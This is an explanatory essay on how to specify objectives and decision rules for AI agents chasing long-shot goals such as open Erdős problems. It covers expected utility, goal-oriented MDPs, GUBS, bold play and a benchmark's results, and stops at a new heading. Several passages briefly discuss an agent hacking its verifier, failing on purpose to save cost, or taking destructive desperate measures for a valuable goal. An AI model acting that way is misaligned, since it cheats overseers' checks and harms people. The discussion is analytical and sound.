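# How to specify AI agents for low-probability, high-stakes goals

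## What a long-shot goal is and what has to be specified

A long-shot goal is one that an agent will probably fail to reach but that would be very valuable to reach, for example proving a conjecture that has been open for fifty years or curing a disease that no drug yet treats. An agent is anything that chooses between actions based on their results. In current usage, an AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools such as a command line and a text editor, often for many hours, and picks its own next step.

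A human scientist who takes on a long shot relies on a lot of unwritten judgment about how much of the budget the idea deserves and when to drop it. Someone who gives the same goal to an AI agent has to write much of that judgment down or accept whatever the agent learned in training. Ordinary instructions are a poor substitute for it. "Do whatever is most likely to work" and "do whatever is worth most on average" are nearly the same advice for an easy task, but they can lead to very different choices when success is unlikely and each attempt costs money.

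### Objectives, decision rules and utility

An agent's objective is the quantity that its designers build it, or its users tell it, to maximize, such as profit or a test score. When an action could lead to any of several outcomes, the objective alone does not determine what the agent should do. The agent also needs a decision rule, which uses the probabilities and values of the outcomes to choose an action.

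The best-known decision rule picks the action with the highest expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. An action with a 10% chance of bringing $1,000, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of $100, which is the average over many repetitions. An agent that follows the rule prefers this gamble to a sure $90. Many people would take the $90, and they are not obviously making a mistake.

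A utility function can represent the preferences of such people. It assigns each outcome a number so that the agent prefers the option with the higher expected number. If an agent's utility is the square root of the dollars it receives, the sure $90 has a utility of about 9.5 and the gamble has an expected utility of about 3.2, so the agent takes the sure money.

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that any agent with consistent preferences over gambles has a utility function of this kind. Their *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* appeared in 1944, and von Neumann and Morgenstern added the derivation as an appendix to the second edition. They started from preferences between "lotteries", their word for gambles with stated probabilities, and as EconPort's *Von Neumann-Morganstern Expected Utility Theory* explains, the utility function comes only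 after a set of assumptions about those preferences. abramdemski, in *VNM Theorem*, counts four assumptions. In plain words:

- The agent can compare any two gambles, if only to call them equally good.
- Its preferences do not run in circles: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- If A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two the agent prefers.

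An agent that meets all four assumptions behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. To construct this function, we assign the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between getting that outcome for sure and taking a gamble with chance p of the best outcome and chance 1 − p of the worst. The assumption about mixtures guarantees that such a p exists. For example, if the best outcome is a full solution to a problem, the worst is nothing at all, and the agent finds a sure partial result exactly as good as a 10% chance of the full solution, then the partial result has a utility of 0.1. The last assumption lets us replace every outcome in a gamble with its equivalent mixture of best and worst. This reduces the gamble to a single chance of the best outcome,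 which is the gamble's expected utility.

Philosophers use such theorems to defend expected utility as a standard of rationality. The encyclopedia article *Decision Theory* sets out the argument in three steps: state conditions on preferences, argue that rationality requires them, and prove that any preferences that meet them fit the formula. The proof is undisputed, but philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent must accept all the conditions, especially the last one above. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* points out that the utilities and probabilities derived from an agent's preferences need not be its actual desires and beliefs, so an AI agent whose choices fit a utility function may contain nothing that resembles one.

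The theorem also leaves open what the agent values, and for long-shot goals this matters most. An agent that assigns utility 1 to "solved" and 0 to everything else meets all four conditions. For this agent, the expected utility of a plan is the goal probability, the chance that a given way of acting achieves the goal, so the agent would spend any sum for any increase in that chance. An agent whose utility is its balance in dollars also meets the conditions, but it weighs the cost of trying against the prize. An instruction to maximise expected utility does not specify which of these utility functions to use.

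### Three kinds of small probability

The word "probability" is also ambiguous. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, expected utility theorists often take a probability to be a person's degree of belief, but the formalism works equally well with objective chances, as von Neumann and Morgenstern read it, or with the degree of belief that the evidence warrants. These readings agree for a fair coin but often differ for long shots, and three cases in particular need separate treatment.

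Testers can measure how often some rare successes occur. If an agent solves about 1 in 50 problems of some type, a tester who runs 149 attempts has a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. At $300 an attempt, the test costs less than $45,000. The tester can then estimate the success rate by counting successes, though the estimate may be rough.

Other long shots are one-off, and their probability is a judgement. A team might put the chance that a new method settles a particular conjecture at 1 in 1,000. Checking that estimate with the same test would take about 3,000 attempts and $900,000, and would make little sense anyway, since there is only one such conjecture and one first use of the method. The team can still give reasons for its estimate, for example that the method needs three independent steps to work, each with a chance of about one in ten. A colleague might answer that the chance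 is 1 in 300, or 1 in 5,000, and they would have something definite to argue about.

Some claimed chances are too small for any evidence to support. Suppose somebody claims that an untested scheme has a 1 in a trillion chance of ending all disease. Testing that by repetition would take some three trillion attempts and, at $300 each, would cost several times the world's annual economic output. A chance this small can still be credible when we understand the process behind it. We know that a fair coin has about a 1 in a trillion chance of landing heads forty times in a row because we know how coins work. But the scheme has no known mechanism or track record, so there is no reason to favour 1 in a trillion over 1 in a quadrillion. That choice changes the expected value by a factor of a thousand, so whoever supplies the number decides the result. Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which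 a stranger promises an immense reward for a small payment, relies on this weakness.

Spending money on unlikely events can still be rational, and safety engineers do it routinely. A jet engine fails roughly once in 400,000 hours of flight, and pilots rehearse the failure in simulators although few of them will ever face it. Accident records and tests of parts provide good evidence for these low probabilities, and the exposure recurs. Airlines operate tens of millions of flights a year, so a one-in-a-million chance of a crash on each flight would mean tens of crashes annually. A precaution that looks pointless on any one flight therefore prevents crashes across the fleet. Large asteroid strikes do not recur in this way within a human lifetime. An asteroid more than ten kilometres wide strikes the Earth roughly once in 150 million years, a chance of about 1 in 1.5 million per century. That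 estimate also rests on evidence, and multiplying it by the size of the loss is a reasonable way to decide how much to spend.

### FrontierMath Erdős

Long shots with a complete record of failures are scarce. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, published one in September 2026. Its raw material is the work of Paul Erdős (1913–1996), who posed many hundreds of mathematical problems. The mathematician Thomas Bloom catalogues them on a website which, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), held 1,217 problems, 652 of them unsolved. Bloom chose 68 that he considered both significant and difficult. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, give his minimum standard: a human's solution to any of them would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. (Strictly, the set holds 68 conjectures that cover 65 numbered problems.)

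To solve a problem, an AI agent must prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The verifier is the test, proof checker or judge that decides whether the agent reached the goal, and here it is a proof checker called Comparator. The agent works without internet access but has mathematical software and an offline library of 476,000 papers. Each of five models made one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time.

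The best model, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved two problems. It disproved problem 74 with a counterexample, for $218 in 15 hours, and proved problem 126 for $247 in 16 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom estimated the expected cost of a solution at roughly $10,000, based on the 3% success rate and the $300 budget.

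The count of two depends on the exact budget limit. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch metered the run at another model's rates, and the attempts that hit the limit had actually spent between $545 and $572. Epoch then corrected the score by accepting only solutions that cost at most $300 at the true prices, which removed a $405 disproof of problem 1. The form of the answer also matters, because an agent could find the right argument and run out of money before writing a version that Comparator would accept. An earlier AI solution to a famous Erdős problem filled 18 pages of ordinary mathematical prose, and its translation into Lean ran to 1.2 million lines.

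Epoch AI also made further attempts with Astra outside the official protocol, with larger budgets and varied set-ups. Counting every attempt, Astra solved five of the 68 problems at least once, for a total of more than $220,000, or about $44,000 per problem solved. The successes were very unevenly spread:

| Problem | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 |
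| 548 | 1 of 3 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 |
| 56 other problems together | 0 of 172 |

The 3% therefore describes the set as a whole, and hardly any single problem seems to have had a 3% chance of being solved. Astra solved problem 74 every time, and its chance on most of the others was probably close to zero at these budgets. A person who gives an agent one open problem does not know in advance which kind it is.

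Nobody can calculate a frequency of success without a record of failures. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao, "Successes are announced and failures are not", and describe the announced solutions as a numerator without a denominator. Frequencies also go out of date quickly. In January 2026 Tao estimated that one to two per cent of the open Erdős problems were simple enough for the AI tools of the day to solve with minimal human help, according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*. In October OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published 372 groups of results, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. That would be a success rate of about 9% if each group settled one problem, but some of the results are only partial progress. OpenAI's *Sharing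 AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took the equivalent of roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, which excludes the thinking spent on failed attempts. By 29 October, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the benchmark's 68 problems had solutions, many of them from OpenAI's release.

### A running example

Suppose an agent can attempt an open problem for $300 per attempt, a solution is worth $500,000, and the first attempt has a 2% chance of success. These values are invented, although the $300 is copied from Epoch's budget and the 2% is close to Astra's score. Epoch puts no price on a solution, and $500,000 is a convenient figure.

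The first attempt has an expected value of 0.02 × $500,000 − $300 = $9,700. In 98 cases out of 100 the agent loses $300, and in the other two it gains $499,700. The attempt breaks even at a 0.06% chance of success, or about 1 in 1,700, so it would still be worth making at an estimated chance of 1 in 1,000, where its expected value is $200. At 1 in a trillion, the prize would have to exceed $300 trillion. The 2% applies only to the first attempt, because a failure is some evidence that the problem is one of the hard ones.

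Even this small example leaves most of the specification unwritten, and real instructions can be just as bare. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, quotes a line from the prompt behind the October results, which told the model that even for an open problem "the intention is that you should resolve it and present a full solution". The line states the goal. It is silent on cost, on odds and on when to give up, and somebody has to settle those matters elsewhere. A full specification involves the following choices, each of which leans on the ones before it:

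1. What the agent maximises. If it is the goal probability, a ten-thousandth attempt is as welcome as the first. If it is expected value, the price counts.
2. How much weight a tiny chance may carry, and in particular whether to accept fanaticism, the view that any sure good is worse than some tiny chance of a large enough good.
3. How to estimate the chance. Someone has to arrive at the 2%, and it may be the agent itself.
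4. How much risk to take, and on whose behalf. A laboratory with a thousand such problems can shrug off a lost $300 more easily than a student with one.
5. How to reward success in training, when an agent that succeeds once in fifty attempts learns almost nothing from the other forty-nine.
6. Which means to allow. A $500,000 prize might seem to justify breaking into the verifier, unless a constraint forbids it, meaning a limit on permitted actions that the value of the goal cannot outweigh.
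7. When to stop, given that each failure lowers the chance of the next attempt.
8. How to test the finished agent, both for the weight that it really gives to small chances and for what it does when it has no honest way to succeed.

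## Choosing what to maximise: the chance of the goal or expected value

Someone who gives an agent a long-shot goal can ask it to maximise either the probability of success or the expected value of its work. These instructions favour the same plan when only two outcomes matter and every plan uses resources of equal value. Suppose success is worth V, failure is worth nothing, and every plan uses resources worth c. A plan that succeeds with probability p then has an expected value of pV − c. Since V and c are the same for every plan, the plan with the highest p also has the highest expected value, for any positive V.

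Most real tasks break one of these conditions. Some plans use more resources than others, and some produce useful partial results when they miss the goal. Some failures can also do more damage than others, such as when an agent publishes a wrong proof instead of honestly reporting that it failed.

### Three plans for one problem

In the running example, a solution to the open problem is worth $500,000. Suppose the agent can carry out only one of three plans. Plan A is the ordinary attempt, which costs $300 and has a 2% chance of success. Plan B is a much longer search, which costs $5,000 and has a 2.5% chance. Plan C attempts only a special case worth $20,000, which costs $300 and has a 90% chance of success.

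| Plan | Chance of a full solution | Expected value, full solution only | Expected value, all results |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | $9,700 | $9,700 |
| B | 2.5% | $7,500 | $7,500 |
| C | 0% | −$300 | $17,700 |

An agent that maximises the probability of the goal picks B. It spends an extra $4,700 to raise that probability by half a percentage point, which works out to $940,000 per solution, almost twice what a solution is worth. An agent that maximises expected value over all results picks C. This may surprise a person who wanted the conjecture settled, because the agent never tries to settle it. If only the full solution counts, the expected-value maximiser picks A.

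The choice also depends on the dollar values assigned to the outcomes. If we raise only the value of a solution, plan C has the highest expected value up to $900,000, plan A between $900,000 and $940,000, and plan B above that. Someone who objects to plan C may therefore have valued the solution too low or the special case too high (A beats C if the special case is worth less than about $11,000).

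### Markov decision processes and dead ends

Researchers in automated planning were studying this choice long before language models existed. In *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, Wellman and Doyle argued that goals alone are not enough for choosing actions, and proposed grounding goals in decision theory. A goal divides outcomes into successes and failures, but choosing a plan also requires knowing how much risk or expense a success justifies.

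The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states, actions, a cost for each action in each state, and a probability for each possible next state, which depends only on the current state and action. Some states are goal states, and the run ends when the agent enters one. A policy specifies which action the agent takes in each state. For the open problem, a state could record how much money is left and whether the agent has found a proof. If an attempt costs $300 and the agent has $200 left and no proof, it is in what planners call a dead end, a state from which it can no longer reach a goal.

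The classic version of the problem asks for the policy with the lowest expected cost of reaching the goal, and assumes that some policy is certain to reach it. Low-probability goals violate that assumption. In this model, an agent in a dead end keeps accumulating cost forever, so if every policy risks a dead end, every policy has an infinite expected cost and the planner can't use expected cost to choose between them. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, worked out what a planner can minimise or maximise instead.

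One option, which planners call MAXPROB, is to ignore cost and maximise the probability of ever reaching a goal state. The best achievable probability is 1 in a goal state. In any other state, the planner averages the best achievable probabilities of the states that could follow each action, weighted by how likely each state is, and takes the action with the highest average. A dead end is a state where the best achievable probability is 0. Under MAXPROB, the agent picks plan B.

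Another option is to charge the agent a finite penalty D for failing. Kolobov and colleagues give the example of someone who has an expensive ticket to a concert in another city but remembers it only on the day. A private jet would almost certainly arrive in time, while a scheduled flight with a connection is much cheaper but might not. The scheduled flight is the sensible choice because missing the concert costs only the price of the ticket. In the running example, the expected cost is 300 + 0.98D under plan A and 5,000 + 0.975D under plan B, so the agent prefers B when D is above $940,000. The threshold is the same as before because a penalty for failure has the same effect on the choice as a prize for success.

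The penalty needs a correction, especially for long shots. If D is $10,000, plan A has an expected cost of $300 + $9,800 = $10,100, so a state in which the agent can still win looks worse than one in which it has already lost. Kolobov and colleagues correct this by letting the agent pay D and quit wherever the expected cost of continuing reaches D. Trying plan A is then better than quitting only if D is above $15,000.

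A penalty also doesn't directly control the chance of success. Kolobov and colleagues describe a choice between two actions, one that costs 3 and always reaches the goal, and one that costs 1 and reaches it half the time. With a penalty of D = 4, the risky action has an expected cost of 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, so the agent is indifferent between certain success and a 50% chance of it.

For some undertakings, no finite penalty for failure seems right. Kolobov and colleagues give the example of climbing Mount Everest, where failure can mean death. For such cases they recommend the rule "highest goal probability first, then lowest cost". They prove that a large enough finite penalty leads to the same policies as this rule. They know of no principled way to calculate how large the penalty must be, but a guess of 500 was enough on all 21 of their benchmark problems, and solving the problems with the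 penalty was at least ten times faster than applying the rule directly.

### The price of putting the goal first

Freire and Delgado (2017), in *GUBS*, object to the "goal probability first" rule. They prove that an agent following it will accept an arbitrarily large increase in cost for an arbitrarily small increase in goal probability. In their example, a person wants to cross a river above a waterfall. A bridge 10,000 metres upstream is completely safe. The person could also walk part of the way and swim, and the further they walk, the less likely the current is to carry them over the falls. Under the rule, they must walk all the way to the bridge, even if the last few kilometres remove only a minute risk.

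The rule has another weakness, which is easy to miss when success is likely. In Kolobov and colleagues' version, cost breaks ties between policies with the same chance of success, but only the cost of runs that reach the goal counts. For a long shot, this leaves out nearly all the money, because most runs fail. Suppose a second plan has the same 2% chance of success as plan A, but costs $250 when it succeeds and $20,000 when it fails. The rule ranks it above plan A, although it costs $19,605 on average. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (Otsubo, 2024) describes a variant that also counts the cost of failed runs, and anybody who applies the rule to a long shot should use that variant.

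Otsubo proposes letting the designer set the highest acceptable probability of failure and having the agent look for the cheapest policy within that limit. If the required chance of success is 2%, the agent picks plan A. If it is 2.25%, the cheapest solution is to toss a coin between A and B, at an average cost of $2,650. Otsubo finds more generally that the best policy under such a limit can be a random mixture of ordinary policies. *Planning with Formal Reachability Guarantees in Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead-Ends* (Roche, Chanel and Watanabe, 2026) addresses the same problem by deriving a formula for a goal reward large enough to guarantee the required chance of success. In two benchmark domains, agents using this method had significantly lower expected costs than agents that put goal probability first. They also avoided a bias towards failure that Roche and colleagues attribute to methods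 with no penalty for giving up, where an agent that has met its required success rate can lower its costs by failing on purpose.

Setting a required chance of success works when the engineer knows roughly what is achievable, but for an open problem they usually don't. In the running example, no plan meets a 3% requirement, while a 1% requirement allows the agent to try less hard than it could.

### GUBS

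Freire and Delgado's alternative is GUBS, short for "Goals with Utility-Based Semantics". It gives each run the utility

U = u(C) + K if the run reaches the goal, and U = u(C) if it does not,

where C is the total cost of the run, u is a function that falls as cost rises but stays between a minimum and a maximum, and K is a fixed bonus for reaching the goal. The agent picks the policy with the highest expected U. If K is larger than the gap between the maximum and minimum of u, the agent prefers any success to any failure, however expensive the success and however cheap the failure. Crispino, Freire and Delgado (2023), in *GUBS criterion*, present the approach as a way to make arbitrary trade-offs between cost and goal probability.

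For example, let u(C) be e^(−C/5,000), with C in dollars, and let K be 2. Spending nothing has a utility of 1, spending $300 has about 0.942, spending $5,000 has about 0.368, and an unlimited bill has 0. This agent prefers a solution that costs a billion dollars, with a utility of 2, to a free failure, with a utility of 1. Yet it declines plan A, because 0.942 + 0.02 × 2 = 0.982, which is less than the 1 it gets for doing nothing. It begins to attempt plan A when K is about 2.9, and it switches to plan B when K is about 115. An agent can therefore prefer any success to any failure and still refuse to spend $300 on a 2% chance. People who tell an agent that the goal "comes before everything else" may not realise that this doesn't settle how much it should spend on a small chance of success.

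Freire and Delgado also prove that an agent gives up a goal probability of P for a lower one, P′, only if P′/P is greater than K/(K + R), where R is the gap between the maximum and minimum of u. If R is 1 and K is above 89, for example, the agent never trades a 90% chance for an 89% chance, no matter how much money that would save. For plans A and B, the ratio is 0.02/0.025 = 0.8, so K = 4 is enough to make the agent choose B.

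The apparent conflict with the figure of 115 above arises because the two calculations treat failure differently. The proof assumes that a run that misses the goal keeps accumulating cost forever and so gets the lowest possible utility. An agent that stops after a failed attempt keeps the rest of its money, and nearly every run at a low-probability goal ends this way. For such an agent, the guarantee depends on the difference between the probabilities instead of their ratio, and K × (P − P′) must be at least R. If the difference is half a percentage point, K must be at least 200 to guarantee that the agent chooses B whatever the costs. A designer who applied the published theorem to a research agent with a stopping rule would set K far too low.

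The shape of u also makes the agent more willing to gamble the more it has already lost. With the function above, spending the first $300 lowers utility by 0.058, but spending another $300 after $10,000 lowers it by only 0.008. Any u with a floor has to flatten out somewhere, so the designer should make sure that the budget runs out before u flattens. Because the effect of spending depends on how much the agent has already spent, the agent also has to keep track of its total, which makes the planning problem larger. *Arbitrary trade-offs between cost and probability-to-goal and heuristic search algorithm* (Crispino, 2023) develops a search method for this larger problem. GUBS also has only one bonus, for one goal, so Plan C gets none, and a designer who values the special case has to add a smaller bonus for it.

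### Bold play

The two objectives conflict more clearly in gambling. Suppose a man has $10 and owes $160 tonight to people who will not accept part payment. He can only get the money by playing roulette, on a wheel with 38 slots where a bet on red pays even money and wins with probability 18/38, or about 47.4%. How should he bet?

To maximise his expected money, he should not bet at all, because he loses an average of 1/19 of every dollar he stakes and no system of bets can change that. To maximise his chance of having $160, he should use what Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage called bold play, which means staking everything he has on each spin, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. Starting from $10, he needs four wins in a row, which has a probability of (18/38)⁴, or about 5%.

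Siegrist, in *How to Gamble If You Must*, gives the formula for a gambler who makes the same small bet every time. If his fortune is x bets, his target is a bets, and q/p is the ratio of the chance of losing a spin to the chance of winning it, he reaches the target with probability ((q/p)^x − 1)/((q/p)^a − 1). Here q/p is 20/18, and the results are:

| Bet on each spin | Chance of reaching $160 |
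|---|---|
| $1 | 9 in 100 million |
| $5 | 0.8% |
| $10 | 2.5% |
| Everything (bold play) | 5.0% |

With $1 bets, he plays about 190 spins on average, so he stakes about $190 in total and can expect to lose almost all of his $10 to the house edge. With bold play, he stakes about $37 on average and can expect to lose about $1.95. Bold play gives him about a 5% chance of reaching $160. No strategy could give him more than 6.25%, because $10 is 6.25% of $160 and his expected fortune cannot grow.

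Dubins and Savage proved that no strategy beats bold play when the game is unfavourable. In a favourable game, though, bold play can do much worse than small bets. A gambler who had the house's edge and won each bet with probability 20/38 would get from $10 to $160 about 65% of the time with $1 bets, but only about 8% of the time with bold play. This suggests that an agent with a long-shot goal does better with many small steps when each one makes progress on average, and with a few large attempts when each small step mostly uses up the budget.

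*Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted* (Schweinsberg, 2018) shows that when the house limits the size of a bet, bold play is no longer the best strategy for many limits. Suppose the target is $100, the limit is $30 and the gambler has $49. If he bets $30 and loses, he has $19, and three wins in a row take him to $38, $68 and $98, which is $2 short. If he bets $29 and loses, he has $20, and three wins take him to $40, $70 and $100. When the chance of winning each bet is small enough, the $29 bet is better. AI agents often work under similar limits, such as a maximum length for each attempt, so advice to stake everything on one attempt is unreliable even for an agent that cares only about the goal.

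### Expected utility as the chance of beating a target

A result by Erio Castagnoli, Marco LiCalzi and Robert Bordley shows that maximising the chance of the goal and maximising expected value have more in common than they seem to. In *Expected Utility Without Utility*, Castagnoli and LiCalzi (1996) observed that we can read a gamble's expected utility as the probability that it does better than some other, independent gamble. In other words, an agent with a bounded utility function (one with a ceiling and a floor) chooses exactly as if it were trying to meet a target without knowing how high the target is.

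We can rescale the utility function so that the worst outcome has utility 0 and the best has utility 1. Utility then rises from 0 to 1 as outcomes improve, as does the probability of having met an unknown target, so we can treat the utility of an outcome x as the probability that the target is x or lower. A plan's expected utility is the average of these probabilities over its possible outcomes, which is the probability that the plan meets the target.

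The three plans illustrate this. Suppose the target is a sum of money that is equally likely to lie anywhere between a loss of $5,000 and a gain of $500,000. After costs, plan A meets it with probability 2.9%, plan B with 2.5% and plan C with 4.5%, so the agent picks C. Ranking the plans by expected value gives the same order. If the agent instead knows that the target is $495,000, the profit from a full solution under plan B, the probabilities are 2%, 2.5% and 0%, and it picks B. The agent maximises its chance of success in both cases, but its beliefs about what counts as success are different.

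Suppose an agent's only goal is to satisfy its client, and it is unsure whether the client would accept the special case. If it estimates more than about a 3% chance that the client would, plan C is more likely than plan B to satisfy the client (0.9 × 3% = 2.7%). A little vagueness about the goal is enough to make the agent settle for an easy substitute instead of pursuing a long shot, so anyone who wants the full solution has to define it exactly.

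The equivalence has limits. Castagnoli and LiCalzi (2006), in *Benchmarking real-valued acts*, note that expected utility covers only the case where the target is independent of what the agent does. This excludes a laboratory trying to beat a rival that uses the same methods, because the rival tends to do well on the same problems. *On Equivalent Target-Oriented Formulations for Multiattribute Utility* adds that when an outcome has several attributes, such as money and time, some utility functions have no equivalent target. Even where the equivalence holds, it only converts a utility function into a distribution of targets, and somebody still has to specify one or the other.

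### The case for pursuing the goal directly

Some people argue for maximising the probability of success when the stakes are extremely high. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed such a rule for humanity as a whole, called "maxipok", which says to maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe kills everybody or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Bostrom offered maxipok as a rule of thumb. It works when survival is so much better than catastrophe that the differences between surviving futures and the downsides of any precaution are tiny in comparison. Maximising the chance of success then also maximises expected value. The rule becomes less convincing if some surviving futures are much better than others.

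Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a different measure in April 2022. He thought humanity would very likely lose control of advanced AI and die out, and suggested that people try to raise the logarithm of the odds of survival. The odds are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of dying out. On this scale, going from 1 in a million to 2 in a million counts as much as going from 1 in 3 to 1 in 2, since both double the odds. He chose this measure partly because people find it hard to work towards doubling a tiny chance when, as he wrote, that "will only take them from 0% to 0%".

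Log odds rise whenever the probability rises, so the two measures rank plans with known chances the same way. They can disagree when the chances are themselves uncertain. Suppose one plan has a 5% chance of success, and another has either a 1% or a 10% chance, with both equally likely. The second plan is better, because its overall chance of success is 5.5%. But its average log odds are the same as those of a plan with a 3.2% chance, so an agent that maximises average log odds picks the first plan. Such an agent can even prefer not to learn something useful, because the news would spread out its estimates. Defenders of log odds treat them as a guide for short-term work, where many small improvements may later add up, and accept that absolute probability is what matters in the end. This defence supports using log odds to chart progress, but it is a poor reason to build them into an agent's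 objective.

Another proposal, *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (landfish, 2022), keeps the goal but changes how to plan for it. It is a reply to Yudkowsky and borrows its idea from the card game Magic: The Gathering, where a player's "outs" are the cards that would still let them win. A player who is far behind should work out which draws could still win and play as though one of them were coming. Limiting the damage is tempting, but it usually leads to a slower defeat.

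The reasoning behind this is sound within limits. A plan's overall chance of winning is the sum of its chances of winning in each situation the player might be in, weighted by how likely each situation is. If the player loses with 38 of the 40 remaining cards whatever they do, those 38 add nothing to any plan's total. The player can ignore them and choose the play that works best with the other two.

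This shortcut fails when several situations are winnable. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a conjecture has a small counterexample, which a search would then find 60% of the time, and a 20% chance that a known technique extends to a proof, which the agent would then complete 10% of the time. An agent that plans for the most winnable case will search for the counterexample, which has a 1.2% chance of success, even though working on the proof has a 2% chance. The agent needs to weigh each situation by its probability. The shortcut also ignores everything except winning. A player with a 1% chance of winning may do better to resign and spend the evening on something else.

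### Convenient assumptions and desperate measures

Yudkowsky warned against planning around comfortable improbabilities, which are unlikely assumptions that would make a problem easier. An agent that makes one such assumption will be inclined to make another. If a plan rests on five assumptions, each with a 50% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is about 3%, and the agent has done nearly all its planning for a situation it is probably not in. One commenter on landfish's post recalls Yudkowsky saying that people can make such an assumption about once before it becomes a bad idea.

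landfish replies that some assumptions are unavoidable. Any plan that succeeds will need several things to go right, and it is legitimate to pick one of them and work on it even if the others look doubtful. This distinction is useful, but it depends on knowing that every route to success needs the assumption. If every known approach to a conjecture requires a certain lemma, assuming the lemma costs nothing in comparison with the alternatives. If only the agent's favourite approach requires it, the assumption lowers that approach's chance and leaves the others untouched. A person can check for the problem by having the agent list its assumptions with a probability for each, and multiply them.

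Other commenters make the more damaging objection that people facing a real problem do not know all their outs, whereas Magic players know what is in their deck. One commenter points out that things may turn out less badly than the player expects, and that a player who has staked everything on a desperate gamble cannot benefit if they do. Suppose an agent believes that ordinary work is hopeless and that a reckless plan has a 2% chance of success. If there is a 10% chance that it has misjudged the situation, and ordinary work would then succeed 40% of the time, ordinary work has a 4% chance overall and is the better choice. landfish answers that finding outs is hard under any approach, and that playing to one's outs may mean spending most of one's time looking for them. That is reasonable advice for a research agent, but following it is hard to distinguish from doing ordinary careful research.

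The approach might also seem to justify extreme acts, since an agent that expects to lose anyway has little to protect. landfish answers that most violent or crazy plans are stupid and unlikely to work. A commenter objects that plans that do enormous damage are much easier to find than plans that solve the problem, so a few readers who draw the wrong conclusion could outweigh many who draw the right one. landfish accepts the concern but adds that people drawn to rash, destructive plans tend to carry them out badly, citing the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo.

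This reply is little reassurance about AI agents, because it relies on the incompetence of the people concerned. It is also incomplete in principle, because an agent that maximises only the probability of its goal gives no weight to the harm it does along the way, and so favours even a stupid plan if it slightly raises the chance of success. Maximising expected value is better only if the designer has included the harm in the calculation, and the agent may still cause that harm if the goal is valuable enough, unless a constraint rules the act out.

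### When predictable loss is acceptable

An agent that maximises expected value will not always play safe, though people sometimes choose goal probability as the objective because they fear it will. In *On expected utility, part 2*, Carlsmith considers a choice between saving one life for certain and a 1% chance of saving 1,000 lives. A person who takes the gamble will almost certainly save nobody, but Carlsmith gives three arguments that they should take it anyway.

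One argument for maximising expected value breaks the small chance into larger ones. Suppose you are always indifferent between saving some number of people for certain and a coin toss that saves twice as many or nobody. Seven such tosses in a row turn one sure life into a 0.8% chance of saving 128. A 1% chance of saving 1,000 is more likely to succeed and saves more people, so it must be better than the one sure life. Another argument starts with an urn of 100 numbered balls, where all 1,000 people live if you draw ball 1. It makes no difference to any one person whether their life depends on ball 1 or ball 2, because both are equally likely. We can therefore move people from ball to ball, without making the gamble better or worse, until each ball saves ten of them. The gamble is then certain to save ten lives. The last argument is based on what the 1,000 people would want if the one sure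 survivor were chosen from them at random. The sure option gives each of them a 0.1% chance of living and the gamble gives each of them 1%, so all of them would choose the gamble.

Not all of these arguments apply to research. Carlsmith admits that lives are an easy case, because their value comes in equal, separate units. A proof can't be divided this way, so the argument that spreads units of value over the balls in an urn doesn't apply. The coin-toss argument still does, since it requires only a willingness to take each toss. But if it is repeated without end for an agent with unbounded utility, it leads to fanaticism. A commenter adds that people may reject the gamble because they doubt that the chance is really 1%. That doubt is sensible for a real long shot, but it concerns the estimate, not the decision rule.

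Carlsmith also insists that a predictable loss is still a loss. Having taken a reasonable gamble doesn't excuse someone from trying to win it, or from caring if it fails. An agent that maximises expected value also has an incentive to keep trying, since each extra percentage point of probability of reaching a $500,000 solution is worth $5,000 to it. It will pursue that percentage point if it costs $1,000, but not if it costs $10,000.

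### Setting the budget by value and spending it on the goal

A laboratory with $5,000 and a list of open problems like the one in the example could spend the money on plan B for one problem, or spend $4,800 running plan A on 16 problems. If the attempts succeed or fail independently, the 16 have about a 28% chance of producing at least one solution, compared with 2.5% for plan B. Their total expected value is $155,200, compared with $7,500 for plan B. An agent whose objective is to solve one named problem has no reason to leave any money for the other 15.

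Somebody therefore has to compare the problems by expected value and decide how much to spend on each. Once that budget is set, every plan within it costs the same if the agent cannot save or reuse unspent money. The agent can then maximise the probability of reaching the goal without wasting money wanted for something else, provided that partial results either count for little or are valued separately. Epoch AI's Erdős benchmark roughly fits this description, since it has a fixed budget and an all-or-nothing verifier.

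An agent that treats its budget as free will spend all of it, even the last dollar on an idea with a one-in-a-million chance of success, so the person who sets the budget should expect to lose the whole amount. The budget also limits only what it covers. If it covers only computing costs, the agent will give no weight to a reviewer's time, other users' access to a shared machine or the security of the verifier.

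## Deciding how much weight a tiny chance may carry

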